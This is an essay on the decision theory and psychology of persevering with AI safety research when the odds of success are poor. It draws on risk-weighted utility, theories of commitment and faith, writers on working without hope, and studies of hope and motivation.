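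Rioux imagines that if the novelists persevere, they have a 50 per cent chance of ending up very poor and without work, a 25 per cent chance of ending up poor and without work, and a 25 per cent chance of success. Suppose these outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 20 to both men, and an ordinary job is worth 8. Persevering gives them a ½ chance of getting at least 4 and a ¼ chance of getting a further 16. Its expected utility is therefore ½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 = 6, so Jules should take the job. If Gabriel uses the square root of each of these probabilities, persevering is worth about 0.71 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10.8, and he should continue.

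Suppose a safety researcher's project has a 1 per cent chance of achieving something worth 1,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. If she stops, she can do something else that is certain to be worth 12.

| Weight she gives to a chance p | Weight on a 1% chance | Value of persevering | Value of stopping | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 0.01 | 10 | 12 | Stop |
| p^0.9 (risk-inclined) | 0.0158 | 15.8 | 12 | Persevere |
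| p² (risk-avoidant) | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 12 | Stop |

In this case hope isn't redundant, because it changes the right answer, but the option it favours has the lower expected value. If 1,000 researchers each faced this choice and all of them stopped, they would produce 12,000 units of value in total. If they all persevered and their projects were independent, they would produce 10,000 on average, and would exceed 12,000 only about one time in five.

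This kind of hope also has limits. With the risk-inclined weighting in the table, the researcher should persevere only if her chance of success is above 0.73 per cent, however hopeful she feels. The threshold under expected utility is 1.2 per cent. Rioux accepts that when the odds are very low, giving up will often be better even for a hopeful person. She also rules out judging an option purely by its best possible outcome. Almost any action has some chance of turning out wonderfully, so that rule would leave a person no way to choose.

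### Humanity's chances matter again

The chance of survival, p, drops out of the expected-value calculation, but not out of Buchak's formula. If Δ is again the researcher's marginal effect, V the value of survival and c the cost of the work to her, the work is better than the other job by

[r(p + Δ) − r(p)]V − c

When r(p) = p, this becomes ΔV − c as before. With any other weighting, the same small increase in the chance of survival counts for more at some starting probabilities than at others. The table gives the weight of this increase as a multiple of its expected value.

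| Chance of survival | Expected utility | Risk-inclined, r(p) = p^0.9 | Risk-avoidant, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.91 | 1.8 |

So a risk-inclined pessimist has more reason to work on AI safety than the usual calculation implies, and a risk-avoidant pessimist has much less. If the researcher adds one in a million to a 3 per cent chance of survival, the 8,000 lives she saves in expectation count as about 10,200 for someone risk-inclined and 480 for someone risk-avoidant. Even 480 lives are worth more than a more pleasant job, so her attitude to risk doesn't change what she should do in this case. Her attitude would matter if her effect were far smaller or the sacrifice far larger.

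It also makes no difference when she chooses between two safety projects that demand the same sacrifice from her, if she cares only whether humanity survives. Because r rises with p, the project with the higher chance of survival also gets the higher score, whatever the shape of r. For example, the scheme that works only if all the leading AI companies cooperate still scores lower than the project that is sure to add a percentage point. Hope of Rioux's kind could affect whether she stays in the field, but it gives her no reason to pick the more exciting project.

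### Objections to weighting risk

Most decision theorists think that a rational person maximises expected utility. Buchak replies that people who know how much they value each outcome and how likely it is must still decide whether to make sure of something fairly good or risk getting less for a chance of something better. She thinks several ways of making that trade-off are reasonable, whereas expected utility theory allows only one.

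She supports this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Both choices seem sensible, but no way of assigning utilities to the three sums makes both maximise expected utility.

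Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that how people actually choose may be irrelevant to how they should choose. The puzzle also supports caution better than it supports hope. People who take the certain million give up a good chance of $5 million to avoid a small chance of getting nothing, whereas Gabriel gives up a secure job for a small chance of success.

Another objection rests on the Sure-Thing Principle. If two options would turn out the same in some event, what happens in that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. Suppose another team has a 50 per cent chance of achieving the full 1,000, whether the researcher perseveres or stops. If it succeeds, the result is 1,000 either way. If it fails, she faces the same choice as before, between a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 and a certain 12.

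With the risk-inclined weighting, persevering now scores 540.7 and stopping scores 541.5, so she should stop. But if she learned that the other team had failed, she should persevere, and if she learned it had succeeded, her choice would make no difference. She therefore stops while waiting for the news, although neither result would give her a reason to stop.

Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, explains how a bookmaker might exploit such reversals. The bookmaker offers someone a choice, tells her whether some event has happened, and then charges her a fee to switch. Buchak replies that this works only on a person who always takes the next step she likes best at the time. A resolute person, who settles on a whole course of action at the start and keeps to it, would not pay. So somebody who weights risk as Gabriel does has an extra reason to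 make commitments and keep them.

Risk-inclined people also seem to accept bets that together are sure to lose money. With r(p) = p^0.9, a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads is worth almost £54, and so is a ticket that pays £100 if it lands tails. Somebody who bought both for £53 each would pay £106 to win £100. Buchak answers that the value of a bet depends on what a person already has. Once somebody owns the first ticket, the second only turns a chance of £100 into a certainty, which is worth about £46 on the same weighting, so they would refuse to pay £53 for it.

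These replies show that a risk-inclined person need not be foolish, but not that she should be risk-inclined. Briggs suggests that risk-weighted theory might supplement expected utility instead of replacing it, because different ideals of rationality might be useful in different circumstances, though Buchak doesn't endorse this. On Briggs's suggestion, a researcher could use expected value for decisions that affect many people and follow her own attitude to risk in planning her life.

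### When other people bear the risk

Gabriel is mostly risking his own career. A safety researcher who turns down a more pleasant job to work on a project that is unlikely to succeed is also risking something of her own. Other people have little reason to object unless her choice leaves them worse off.

Suppose that 1,000 people are in danger, and she can use a grant to fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save 12 of them, though nobody knows which 12. The second has a 1 per cent chance of saving everybody. If she is risk-inclined, she may prefer the second, but it gives each person a 1 per cent chance of being saved instead of 1.2 per cent. Any of them who simply wanted to live would ask her to choose the first. Her preference for long shots would hardly justify refusing, just as a trustee's would hardly justify betting a child's inheritance on a horse.

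Her hope can therefore reasonably decide the choice when only her own comfort is at stake. If she is spending other people's money, or her project might lower the chance of survival, she needs a reason that the people affected could accept. A higher expected benefit is a better candidate for that reason than her own attitude to risk.

This requires her to be hopeful about some things and cautious about others. Buchak's original theory gives each person a single risk function for all their choices. Rioux thinks it should allow more than one, since people can be hopeful about their careers and cautious about a sports injury. The philosopher Brad Armendt discusses this question in *On Risk and Rationality*. Rioux quotes his comparison to a state that lets drivers depart from the speed limit in any way they like, as long as they always depart from it in the same way. It is hard to see why that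 kind of consistency should matter.

### Finishing what one starts

Even a researcher who follows expected value exactly can have trouble with a long project, because her estimates keep changing. In September 2026, the outlook for restraint in AI development shifted within days. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to coordinate the pace of AI progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and Elon Musk backed him. By 14 September, according to Axios, President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI.

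A researcher might be planning a five-year project that will matter only if the companies slow down, and that is worth starting only if the chance of a slowdown is above 15 per cent. She might have estimated that chance at 10 per cent before the essay, 20 per cent after Altman's reply and 12 per cent after Trump's. If she acted on each estimate immediately, she would start the project and abandon it in the same week.

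Suppose that swings of this kind give her a 20 per cent chance of quitting each year. The probability that she finishes is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If she reconsidered in only two of the five years, it would be 64 per cent. When a project is worthless until it is finished, it therefore helps a lot to have someone who doesn't keep reconsidering whether to continue.

Someone who calculates expected value carefully should be steadier than this, though. Suppose a project takes five years, each year takes 10 units of effort, and the finished project will be worth 100 of the same units if its central idea turns out to be right. At the start, the idea needs at least a 50 per cent chance of being right to justify the work. After two years it needs only 30 per cent, and in the last year only 10 per cent. Quitting wouldn't recover the effort she has already spent, so the calculation gives her more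 and more reason to finish. Bad news is most likely to stop her early on, when the most work remains.

She can also see in advance that she tends to overreact to the news. The plan with the highest expected value may then be to start the project and review it once a year. But if her estimate falls in March and the review is in September, stopping at once may have the higher expected value when she recalculates in March. She needs a reason to stick to the plan, or a way to avoid recalculating until September.

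### Plans, resolutions and faith

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that intentions do this job. As Mason (2021) explains in *Hoping and Intending*, Bratman treats an intention as a plan that controls what a person does unless something interferes. The plan is stable, because most new information isn't enough to make her reconsider it. It also narrows her choices. If the researcher intends to finish an experiment by June, she doesn't have to consider every invitation to spend May abroad, and she notices facts that bear on the experiment. People with limited time need such plans because they would get little done if they weighed all their options every morning.

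In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. A researcher who knows that grim news makes her want to quit might resolve in January not to decide anything in the week after a major AI release. When that week comes, she may sincerely judge that she should leave. In Holton's view, she can still be rational to keep her resolution, because it can be reasonable not to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have led her to quit. Neither Bratman's plans nor Holton's resolutions require her to feel hopeful.

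Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, argues that even a person who never overreacts can have reason to commit herself. In the paper's example, Mary is choosing a business partner. She is 90 per cent sure that her colleague Andy is innocent of fraud, but an investigation will soon report. A partnership with Andy is worth 9 to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a safe partnership with Bob is worth 7. Mary is risk-avoidant, with the risk function r(p) = p².

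Choosing Andy now is worth −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1, slightly more than choosing Bob. The report could be wrong, but if it finds Andy guilty, her credence in his innocence will fall to 83 per cent. Choosing Andy will then be worth only about 5.9, and she will want to switch to Bob. But before she sees the report, planning to switch if it finds Andy guilty is worth 7.05, slightly less than the 7.1 from planning to stay with him regardless. So by her current estimate, her best option is to commit to Andy and ignore the report.

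Buchak calls this kind of commitment faith. It helps protect Mary from abandoning a good decision because of inconclusive evidence, which is almost certain to turn up over a long project. If the investigation proved that Andy was guilty, though, she should abandon him. Buchak also explains that people make public vows because a vow makes it worse to back out, which helps them keep a commitment they will later be tempted to drop.

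Without the squaring, Mary would not need faith in this example. By ordinary expected utility, staying with Andy is worth 8 before the report and about 7.3 after a guilty verdict, so she would stay anyway.

Buchak's argument applies only to someone who is already fairly confident, expects any bad news to be inconclusive, and either avoids risk or stands to lose something by waiting. A researcher who gives humanity a 3 per cent chance of survival isn't confident of that outcome, but she might be 90 per cent sure that her method of testing AI models is sound. She could then reasonably commit to the method through a few failed experiments. She can't simply add this argument to Rioux's, though, because Buchak's Mary commits to Andy out of caution, while Rioux's Gabriel perseveres because he likes long shots.

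Faith may suit AI safety poorly for another reason. According to *Inquiring about the future* (2024), faith and hopefulness both help people stay committed to uncertain ends, but someone with genuine faith stops asking whether what they have faith in is true, which a hopeful person need not do. A researcher who hopes her method works can therefore keep looking for evidence that it fails, and if she stopped looking, she would endanger the people who relied on it.

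### Hope or intention?

If plans and resolutions can sustain a project, hope may be unnecessary. Mason would deny that they are alternatives, because she thinks intentions are part of hope. On her account, a person hopes for something if she values it, regards it as uncertain, and shapes her intentions around it as a result. For Mason, these intentions distinguish hoping from wishing. Someone can wish to be better at tennis and do nothing about it, but if she says she hopes to be better, it makes sense to ask whether she is practising.

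People can form intentions that fit their hopes even when they can't do much to bring about what they hope for. A researcher who pays into a pension has a plan that makes sense only if humanity survives long enough for her to retire. Hope can also rule out some plans. Mason imagines someone who says she hopes to win a competition but has bought a ticket home for a date before the final round, and can't afford another. Her claim seems insincere or confused.

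Mason's account explains why hope lasts. Intentions are stable, so a person who has built her plans around an outcome won't give up on it at the first bad news. But the account also makes hope very easy to have. Mason accepts that someone who goes to a shop intending to buy ice cream, if there is any, hopes there will be some. By the same standard, a researcher who values survival, thinks it uncertain, and plans her career around it because of an expected-value calculation already hopes for it, even if she feels nothing. Hope then supports her commitment, but only because Mason's definition of hope includes the intention that keeps her committed.

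Jackson (2020), in *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, gives defenders of expected value a different way to agree that hope supports commitment. She thinks people's hope can justify acting as if something were true because they want it very much, even though they think it unlikely. Someone who hopes the ice on a lake is solid shouldn't cross it merely to shorten her walk. But if her child is trapped on the far side and she can't reach him any other way, the same hope may justify trying, because she has far more to gain even though the ice is no more likely to hold.

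Jackson uses this to explain how people can keep their commitments after bad news. A religious person may begin by believing that God exists, lose that belief but keep her faith, and eventually have only hope, at a credence of perhaps 20 per cent. She can still have reason to pray and go to church if she thinks that knowing God would be valuable enough. An AI safety researcher could start by expecting humanity to survive and keep working after her credence has fallen to 3 per cent. In each case probability and desire justify carrying on, much as they do in an expected-value calculation. Jackson allows that hope may motivate people in other ways, but her argument that the commitment is rational doesn't depend on this.

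The case for hope as something more than intention and desire may be stronger for groups, which Pettit thinks need a shared hope to hold together. Suppose that a safety project needs all five members of a team to stay, that success would be worth 20 to each of them, and that each would give up something worth 10 by staying. If a member thinks each of her four colleagues has an 80 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent. Staying is then worth about 8 to her, less than she would give up, so she should leave. If the team's shared hope raises each person's chance of staying to 95 per cent, the chance that all four stay rises to 81 per cent. Staying is now worth about 16 to her, so she should stay by ordinary expected value. Hope has increased the difference her staying makes to the chance of success, so she doesn't need to weight the odds as Gabriel does. Signed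 contracts might have had the same effect, but a team whose members can't be forced to stay may have to rely on hope.

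## Working without hope: dignity, duty, loyalty and acceptance

A team can also stay together because its members promised each other they would, or because each would be ashamed to leave the others with the work. Some people think a researcher with motives like these can keep going without any hope, and without redoing the expected-value calculation whenever she feels like quitting.

Akash argued for this in *Fighting without hope*, which separates three things that usually go together. "Epistemic hope" means thinking a plan is likely to work. "Emotional hope" means feeling good about the plan, whatever its chances. "Effort" is the time, energy and resources a person puts into it.

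Three imaginary people illustrate how someone can work hard without expecting to succeed or feeling good. Alice thinks her plan is 80 per cent likely to work, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than a 10 per cent chance, but he is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on such a difficult problem, and he works hard too. Carol gives hers the same low chance and is frustrated with herself, and perhaps with her colleagues and her whole civilisation, but she also works hard.

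To explain why Carol bothers, Akash first says that she just does, then suggests some motives. Carol may think that fighting is dignified, or that it makes sense when forecasts are so uncertain. She may do it out of habit, to impress her friends, because she sees herself as a person who tries, because she has nothing better to do, or because she has something to protect. These motives differ in how much they depend on the outcome. If Carol learned that nothing could help, wanting to protect something would no longer give her a reason to work, but she might continue out of habit.

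On the standard account, Carol still hopes. She thinks her plan has some chance, and her disappointment suggests that she wants it to work. But she lacks substantial hope, because the thought of success doesn't lift her spirits. Carol is a fictional character, and Akash, who admits to feeling like her at times, doesn't claim to know how long a person can work in that state.

The post still uses expected-value reasoning. One thing that helped Akash in low moments was remembering that people can't feel the size of large numbers, and so may underrate the expected value of their own careers. Another was asking whether low motivation was a sign of a problem with the current plan.

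### Dignity and defiance

In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed aiming for dignity, meaning how well a person and the rest of humanity behave, which he measured by the log odds of survival. But one commenter on his post felt that helping humanity die with dignity was the same as giving up, whatever the odds, and doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for it. They wanted an extravagantly enjoyable future and couldn't motivate themselves to work for anything less. They intended to think carefully, make a plan, put on some rousing music and get to work. If humanity survived, they could look back on having risen to the occasion.

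A defiant person like this focuses on the future she wants and refuses to base her effort on the odds. Another commenter described how that can go wrong. Someone decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. They grow more pessimistic over the years, but the stakes seem too high to stop. They would have done better to choose a less ambitious goal, such as inventing a flying car. Defiance helps with very hard problems, but a defiant person may not notice when her problem is impossible.

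A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both the original post and the defiant reply. The colleague thought that Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and the commenter against losing motivation, and that different people need different protection. The colleague advised readers to try several attitudes, keep whichever worked for them, and be very picky about whose advice they took.

This is sensible, but a researcher may not find out for years if an attitude makes her choose worse projects, even though she will know within a week whether it helps her get to work.

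### Loyalty to colleagues

A loyal researcher focuses on the people she works with. Akash recommended spending time with honest people who have fighting spirit, and remembering that MIRI's staff had kept working for over a decade, apparently with little hope of either kind. Loyalty has an advantage over any motive that depends on the distant outcome, because she can tell by the end of the day whether she let a colleague down, even though she will probably never know whether her experiment affected humanity's chances.

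Loyalty to colleagues can stop motivating a researcher when those colleagues leave. Also, if she comes to suspect that her team's work is speeding up dangerous AI, her affection for the team gives her a reason to stay and a reason not to examine that suspicion too closely. Wanting to impress her friends has a similar weakness, since it leads to useful work only if useful work impresses them.

### Acceptance

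One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that a person can believe that the world is doomed and that nothing she does will make any difference, and still be at peace and work hard to prevent the doom. The writer compares this to computer games that people play with enthusiasm even though the enemies keep getting stronger until they defeat the player. The writer concedes that players can at least see how long they have lasted.

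The writer's method is to stop wanting the doom to go away and to stop grasping at hope. The writer suspects meditation made this possible and admits the feeling might not last. The method applies only to emotions, and the writer still reasons about consequences and tries to make the biggest contribution possible.

If it's literally true that nothing she does makes a difference, her marginal effect is zero on every project, and reasoning about consequences can't tell her which to choose. The writer's closing story suggests that futility is usually an exaggeration. The writer was losing an online strategy game so badly that they only had the resources to build bags of dirt. They kept defending, the opponent grew careless, and the writer eventually won with the dirt. The writer told the story as an example of having been wrong to think that their actions didn't matter.

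Peace may also be the wrong emotion for some of the work. A campaigner, for example, may want some anger. A parent who commented on the post said that fury at people who endanger everyone's children was healthy, that it brought researchers together, and that public outrage might slow dangerous technology. Listeners may doubt a person who calmly tells them that everyone is going to die. But the parent admitted that anger makes people less accurate and more tribal, and can lead to violence, so a researcher checking data may want calm.

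### Deciding to stay sane

In his December 2025 post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes three ways he stays sane. First, as a fiction writer, he considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and he declines to become one. Second, he remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, so he pays attention to the world rather than to his feelings about it. Third, he decides to stay sane.

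He explains the decision by describing how he occasionally gets himself out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, then lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false about how likely he is to get up. Likewise, he refuses to picture himself falling apart when the news gets worse.

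Yudkowsky's practice of picturing what he is about to do resembles Pettit's working assumption, because in both cases a person acts on something she need not believe. But Pettit's hopeful person acts as if the world will cooperate, while Yudkowsky pictures only his own next action. A researcher who pictures herself opening a data file at nine o'clock won't choose the wrong project by overestimating the goodwill of AI companies. She gets some of the benefit Pettit attributes to hope, with much less risk to her plans.

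Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to reproduce his methods for staying sane. He offers them as a reminder that sanity is a skill, which other people may acquire in other ways. He makes an exception for people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry, who may need medication instead.

A commenter objected that staying sane requires knowing what to do as well as what to avoid. Somebody who found meaning in leaving a mark on a lasting world may not know how to respond sensibly to its end. Someone replied with a basic plan, which was to stay still and die quietly until a better plan came to mind. Staying still is better than going mad, but it produces no safety research. Deciding to stay sane removes an obstacle to that research, but people still need a reason to do it.

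### Whimsy

*Dying with Whimsy* combines acceptance with having fun. Its author feels that AI will transform everything within one to four years and puts the risk of an extinction-level event at about 50 per cent, dismissing figures below 10 or above 90 per cent as overconfident. The author advises people who feel a frantic urge to do something to follow it, and thinks they will probably come up with ideas, discover that others are already trying most of them, feel hopeless, and then find some modest work that still needs doing. Meanwhile, the author encourages them to take the trip they have been putting off, sing karaoke, and wear cat ears if they have always wanted to.

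One commenter liked the spirit of this but worried that speaking of doom as if it were nearly certain does more harm than good. That is unfair as a description of the author's forecast, but the commenter was mainly concerned about emotional advice that depends on a forecast, such as making the next few years the best ones because life may be very short. A researcher who took this as a reason to spend all her savings would, on the author's odds, have about an even chance of surviving with no money left. The author does warn against recklessness, since things might turn out fine. The commenter wanted people to find a way of working well whatever they think the odds are, so that they don't need a new one each time their estimate changes.

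### Work that is never finished

The philosopher Kathryn Norlock gives a more systematic account of how to go on without expecting to win. In *Perpetual Struggle*, Norlock (2018) writes that "when it comes to evils caused by human beings, the situation is hopeless". By evils she means terrible harms that people foreseeably and culpably inflict, such as genocide and unjust war. Each generation has to learn from scratch what the last one took a lifetime to learn, and may fail to learn it or may put it to some new and worse use. Even perfectly just institutions can't guarantee that the people in them will behave well.

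She is particularly concerned about students and workers in public policy and the helping professions, who can burn out when they realise this. She thinks they should aim to become skilled at resisting oppression and living well in spite of it, rather than to end it for good. Housekeepers don't expect to wash the dishes only once, and schools don't close when a class graduates. People can also enjoy work that is never finished.

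Norlock answers the objection that this makes everyone a contented Sisyphus by denying that there is a hill. People feel that they keep sliding back, Norlock argues, only because they imagine progress as a climb to a summit.

She gives up the hope that evils will end, but not hope in general. She thinks people can't help hoping for ordinary things, like the arrival of a bus, and that fighting this would waste their energy. She says she is arguably replacing hope for one kind of goal with hope for another. A researcher who followed her advice would still hope, but for smaller things they have some chance of achieving.

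Norlock's view fits some AI safety work well. Testers who find a dangerous flaw in this year's AI model will have to test next year's too, and that doesn't make the first test a failure. But unlike a housekeeper's bad day, extinction is irreversible. Suppose humanity has to get through ten generations of AI models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody because testers missed a flaw. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. So although testers can take pride in doing the same job repeatedly, they can't calmly accept even one failure of this kind.

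### Duty and "blue hope"

Other people work because they think they owe it to somebody. In *Pesimismo con esperanza*, the Spanish edition of *Hopeful Pessimism*, van der Lugt (2026) argues that people don't need to feel hopeful to keep fighting. She thinks resistance movements have drawn on hope, but also on despair, anger and grief, and most of all on justice and duty. Writing mainly about climate change, she argues that activists who count on success soon burn out when they meet setbacks, whereas pessimists can keep going for a long time.

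New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* describes one of her examples, the Jewish uprising in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. The fighters had almost no prospect of victory, but she thinks justice, dignity and solidarity justified the revolt. In The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025), she also draws on Camus, whose philosophy of action she calls "stripped from any confidence of victory". Mares (2025) explains in *Imagine Sisyphus happy* that Dr Rieux, in Camus's novel *The Plague*, treats the sick because it is his duty, though he can save few of them. His friend Tarrou helps out of solidarity.

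Van der Lugt distinguishes "green hope", which expects a good outcome, from "blue hope", which doesn't. The names come from two versions of a painting by G. F. Watts, in which a blindfolded figure listens to the last string of a broken lyre. Green hope is close to what most philosophers call optimism, so a person can give it up and still hope in the ordinary sense.

Blue hope is harder to define. Van der Lugt writes that a pessimist always has hope because the future is always uncertain, which fits the standard account. But Mares connects blue hope with the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who spoke of "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out", which isn't hope for an outcome. Rochelle (2025), in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, likewise traces blue hope to a sense of justice or duty, the feeling that something had to be done. First Things' *Hope Without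 God?* quotes van der Lugt as defining it as "sustained action in the face of likely failure, motivated by love and determination". If blue hope is simply sustained action, it can't explain what sustains the action, and the explanation must be love, determination or duty.

So she keeps the word and changes much of its meaning. The reviewer in First Things thinks the result is confused, because activists who believe it is too late are irrational to hope, and those who secretly doubt it aren't pessimists. The reviewer overlooks people in between, such as a researcher who gives survival a 3 per cent chance. The objection is stronger against someone who puts the chance at zero. Such a person could still have a duty to comfort people or tell them the truth, but hardly a duty to save them.

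A duty to act on climate change also has support that a duty to work on AI safety may lack, because campaigners who miss their target may still prevent some warming and some deaths. Mares reports that van der Lugt dislikes comparing climate change to a comet, because its harm is neither immediate nor total. Extinction by AI would be much more like the comet. If it happens, a safety researcher's work will probably have saved nobody, so her duty has to rest on the small chance of success or on the value of having tried.

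Duty also gives less guidance in AI safety than on climate. On climate, van der Lugt says "we know what we have to do", according to New Humanist, but AI safety researchers often don't know. A researcher with a duty to prevent catastrophe still has to estimate marginal effects to decide whether to build tools for detecting dangerous systems or campaign for a ban. Some people also mistake guilt for duty. Akash contrasts moral commitments with "false shoulds", and suggests remembering Irena Sendler, who helped to smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. A researcher who merely feels she should be working might do better to ask what she is actually committed to.

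### What limited willpower requires

The argument that people need hope starts from a real weakness, which is that people can undervalue later benefits. In the earlier example, the researcher skipped worthwhile work because a later benefit of 10 felt like only 7, less than the work's burden of 8. Acting as if success were slightly more likely would get her to do the work, but so would other things.

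| What helps her | How large the benefit feels today | How large the cost feels today | Does she work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 8 | No |
| She acts as if her work added 1.2 points to the chance of success, not 1 | 8.4 | 8 | Yes |
| A colleague is waiting for her results, and not letting him down is worth 2 to her today | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| A fixed routine makes starting easier | 7 | 6 | Yes |

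Loyalty gives her an added reward today, and habit reduces the effort the work takes. Neither requires her to act as if success were more likely than it is. If motives like these work for her, her limited willpower shows only that she needs some support besides the calculation, and that support needn't be hope.

People who think hope is essential can reply that it does more than keep a researcher working. Betsy's hope of finishing a marathon led her to look for better ways to train. A researcher who works from habit may put in the same hours without looking for a better approach. This matters less for somebody who runs the same safety test on every new AI model than for somebody who designs the test, because designing it takes more invention.

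Loyalty can also distort her choices, much as hope can. Suppose two projects take equal effort. The first brings a later benefit worth 10 and gratitude from her colleagues worth 2 to her today. The second brings a later benefit worth only 5 but gratitude worth 6. The first is better, by 12 to 11, even if the gratitude counts in full. But if she chooses on the day, she discounts the later benefits by 30% and the gratitude not at all. The first project then feels worth 7 + 2 = 9 and the second 3.5 + 6 = 9.5, so she picks the second. If she chose the day before, she would discount the benefits and the gratitude equally and pick the first. She is therefore safer choosing the project by its expected value, then telling her colleagues when they can expect the results.

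### Hope under another name

Defenders of hope can also reply that many people who claim to have given it up still have it. The political theorist Mathias Thaler argues that writers who think it is too late to prevent the collapse of civilisation remain invested in a kind of radical hope, even though they reject mainstream environmental activism. The term "radical hope" comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who studied how the Crow people of North America looked for new meaning after losing the way of life in which their values made sense.

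Some advice to AI safety researchers seems to call for working without hope but still relies on it. A commenter on Akash's post praised tragic heroes who fight on and lose, and urged people to keep fighting even if it seemed irrational. The commenter's reason was that a firm commitment keeps people going until new information comes in, a better strategy appears or "the cavalry arrives".

We can test the reply by imagining a person who learns for certain that humanity will not survive. If hope for survival moved her, she should lose her motive. The defiant commenter on "Death With Dignity" would lose most of theirs, because their energy came from picturing a wonderful future and imagining how they would look back on their efforts once it arrived. They wanted that future, thought it possible and organised their work around it, which makes this a clear case of substantial hope without optimism.

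Now suppose Carol works mostly from habit and because a colleague relies on her. After the same news, she would probably still come in on Monday. She did hope for survival in the thin sense of the standard account, but that hope wasn't why she came to work. The reply is right about the defiant commenter, but it doesn't fit Carol. A defender of hope could insist that whatever keeps Carol going must be hope, but that would make "people need hope to keep going" true by definition, and a researcher who feels no hope couldn't use it to decide what to do.

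A real Carol might be wrong about herself. If she had the hidden optimism that Bloom suspects in some pessimists, she could easily believe that only habit was keeping her at work. But if Carol is right about her motives, they have a serious drawback, because on the Monday after the news she would be at her desk, finishing an experiment that could no longer help anyone. The defiant commenter would stop working and perhaps go home to their family.

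## What studies show about hope and effort at poor odds

Psychologists have studied what keeps people giving, campaigning and protesting when they can't expect to solve the whole problem. Some of this work bears on whether a calculation is enough to motivate people and whether hope adds anything to it. The evidence is indirect, because Carol is imaginary and nobody has tested the defiant commenter.

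### Does a larger benefit motivate people more?

Most people don't seem to be moved only by expected value. Someone who was would give more where her gift did more good, and the existence of other people she couldn't help wouldn't discourage her from giving.

Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one hungry child offered 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two, and learned that their money would help only one of them, offered 20.2. The gap was roughly half a standard deviation. Because the students had the money in hand, this result is closer to real behaviour than most in the field.

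A krona would have done the same good either way, but the child who would get nothing seems to have discouraged the students who read about two children. They may instead have disliked not knowing which child they would be helping. In a second experiment, with 104 students, some participants therefore learned exactly which of seven children they could help. Participants rated the "warm glow" they would feel if they gave, from 0 to 7. The average was 3.3 when the child appeared alone and 2.5 when she appeared beside six children who would get no help.

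A third experiment asked 543 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how they expected to feel about helping children. Helping one child scored 54.9 when nobody was left out, 50.8 when one other child was left out, and 47.1 when six were. Helping two children with nobody left out scored 55.8, barely more than helping one. These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals.

Västfjäll and colleagues call the effect pseudoinefficacy because help that works feels useless beside the need it can't meet. They link it to earlier experiments with larger numbers. People were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000. People also rated a programme that saved two lives a year more highly when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were.

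A pessimistic safety researcher is in a similar position. Her work might save 8,000 lives in expectation but would still leave nearly 8 billion people in danger. If she reacts as these participants did, saving those 8,000 will move her less than saving 8,000 people out of 10,000 would. So the experiments count against the idea that anyone who accepts the calculation will be moved as much as it warrants.

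These findings are much weaker evidence that she needs hope. She might do just as well by thinking about the people she can help rather than those she can't. The students who read about two children still gave away more than a quarter of their money. Someone who chose her career by comparing expected values may also have learned to correct for this bias, though Västfjäll and colleagues did not study such people.

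People do seem to care whether their own contribution matters. In *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas (2013) ask why people who believe in their group's strength are more likely to join in, when a rational member who cares only about her own gains would stay at home if the group were strong enough to win without her. Part of the explanation may be what they call participative efficacy, a person's belief that her own effort adds something to the group's. They found that it helps predict who will take part, even allowing for other motives. Of everything psychologists measure in this field, it is the closest to a person's estimate of her marginal effect.

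### Hope and climate action

If large benefits often fail to move people, hope might supply some of the missing motivation. Most of the research on this concerns climate change. A meta-analysis by Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), *Hopium or empowering hope?*, pooled the results of 46 studies to estimate an average effect. The studies covered many kinds of engagement, from eating less meat to lobbying officials. Only five observed what people did. The others relied on people's reports of what they had done, would do or would support.

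In the 39 studies that had data on both hope and engagement, the average correlation between them was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in hope therefore account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in engagement. But the correlation depended a great deal on what people were hopeful about.

| What people felt hopeful about | Studies | Average correlation with engagement |
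|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A particular goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change being a minor problem, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

A safety researcher who hopes her experiment will be useful is like the people in the top row, while someone who hopes AI will turn out safe without anyone's help is like those in the bottom row and probably won't become a safety researcher.

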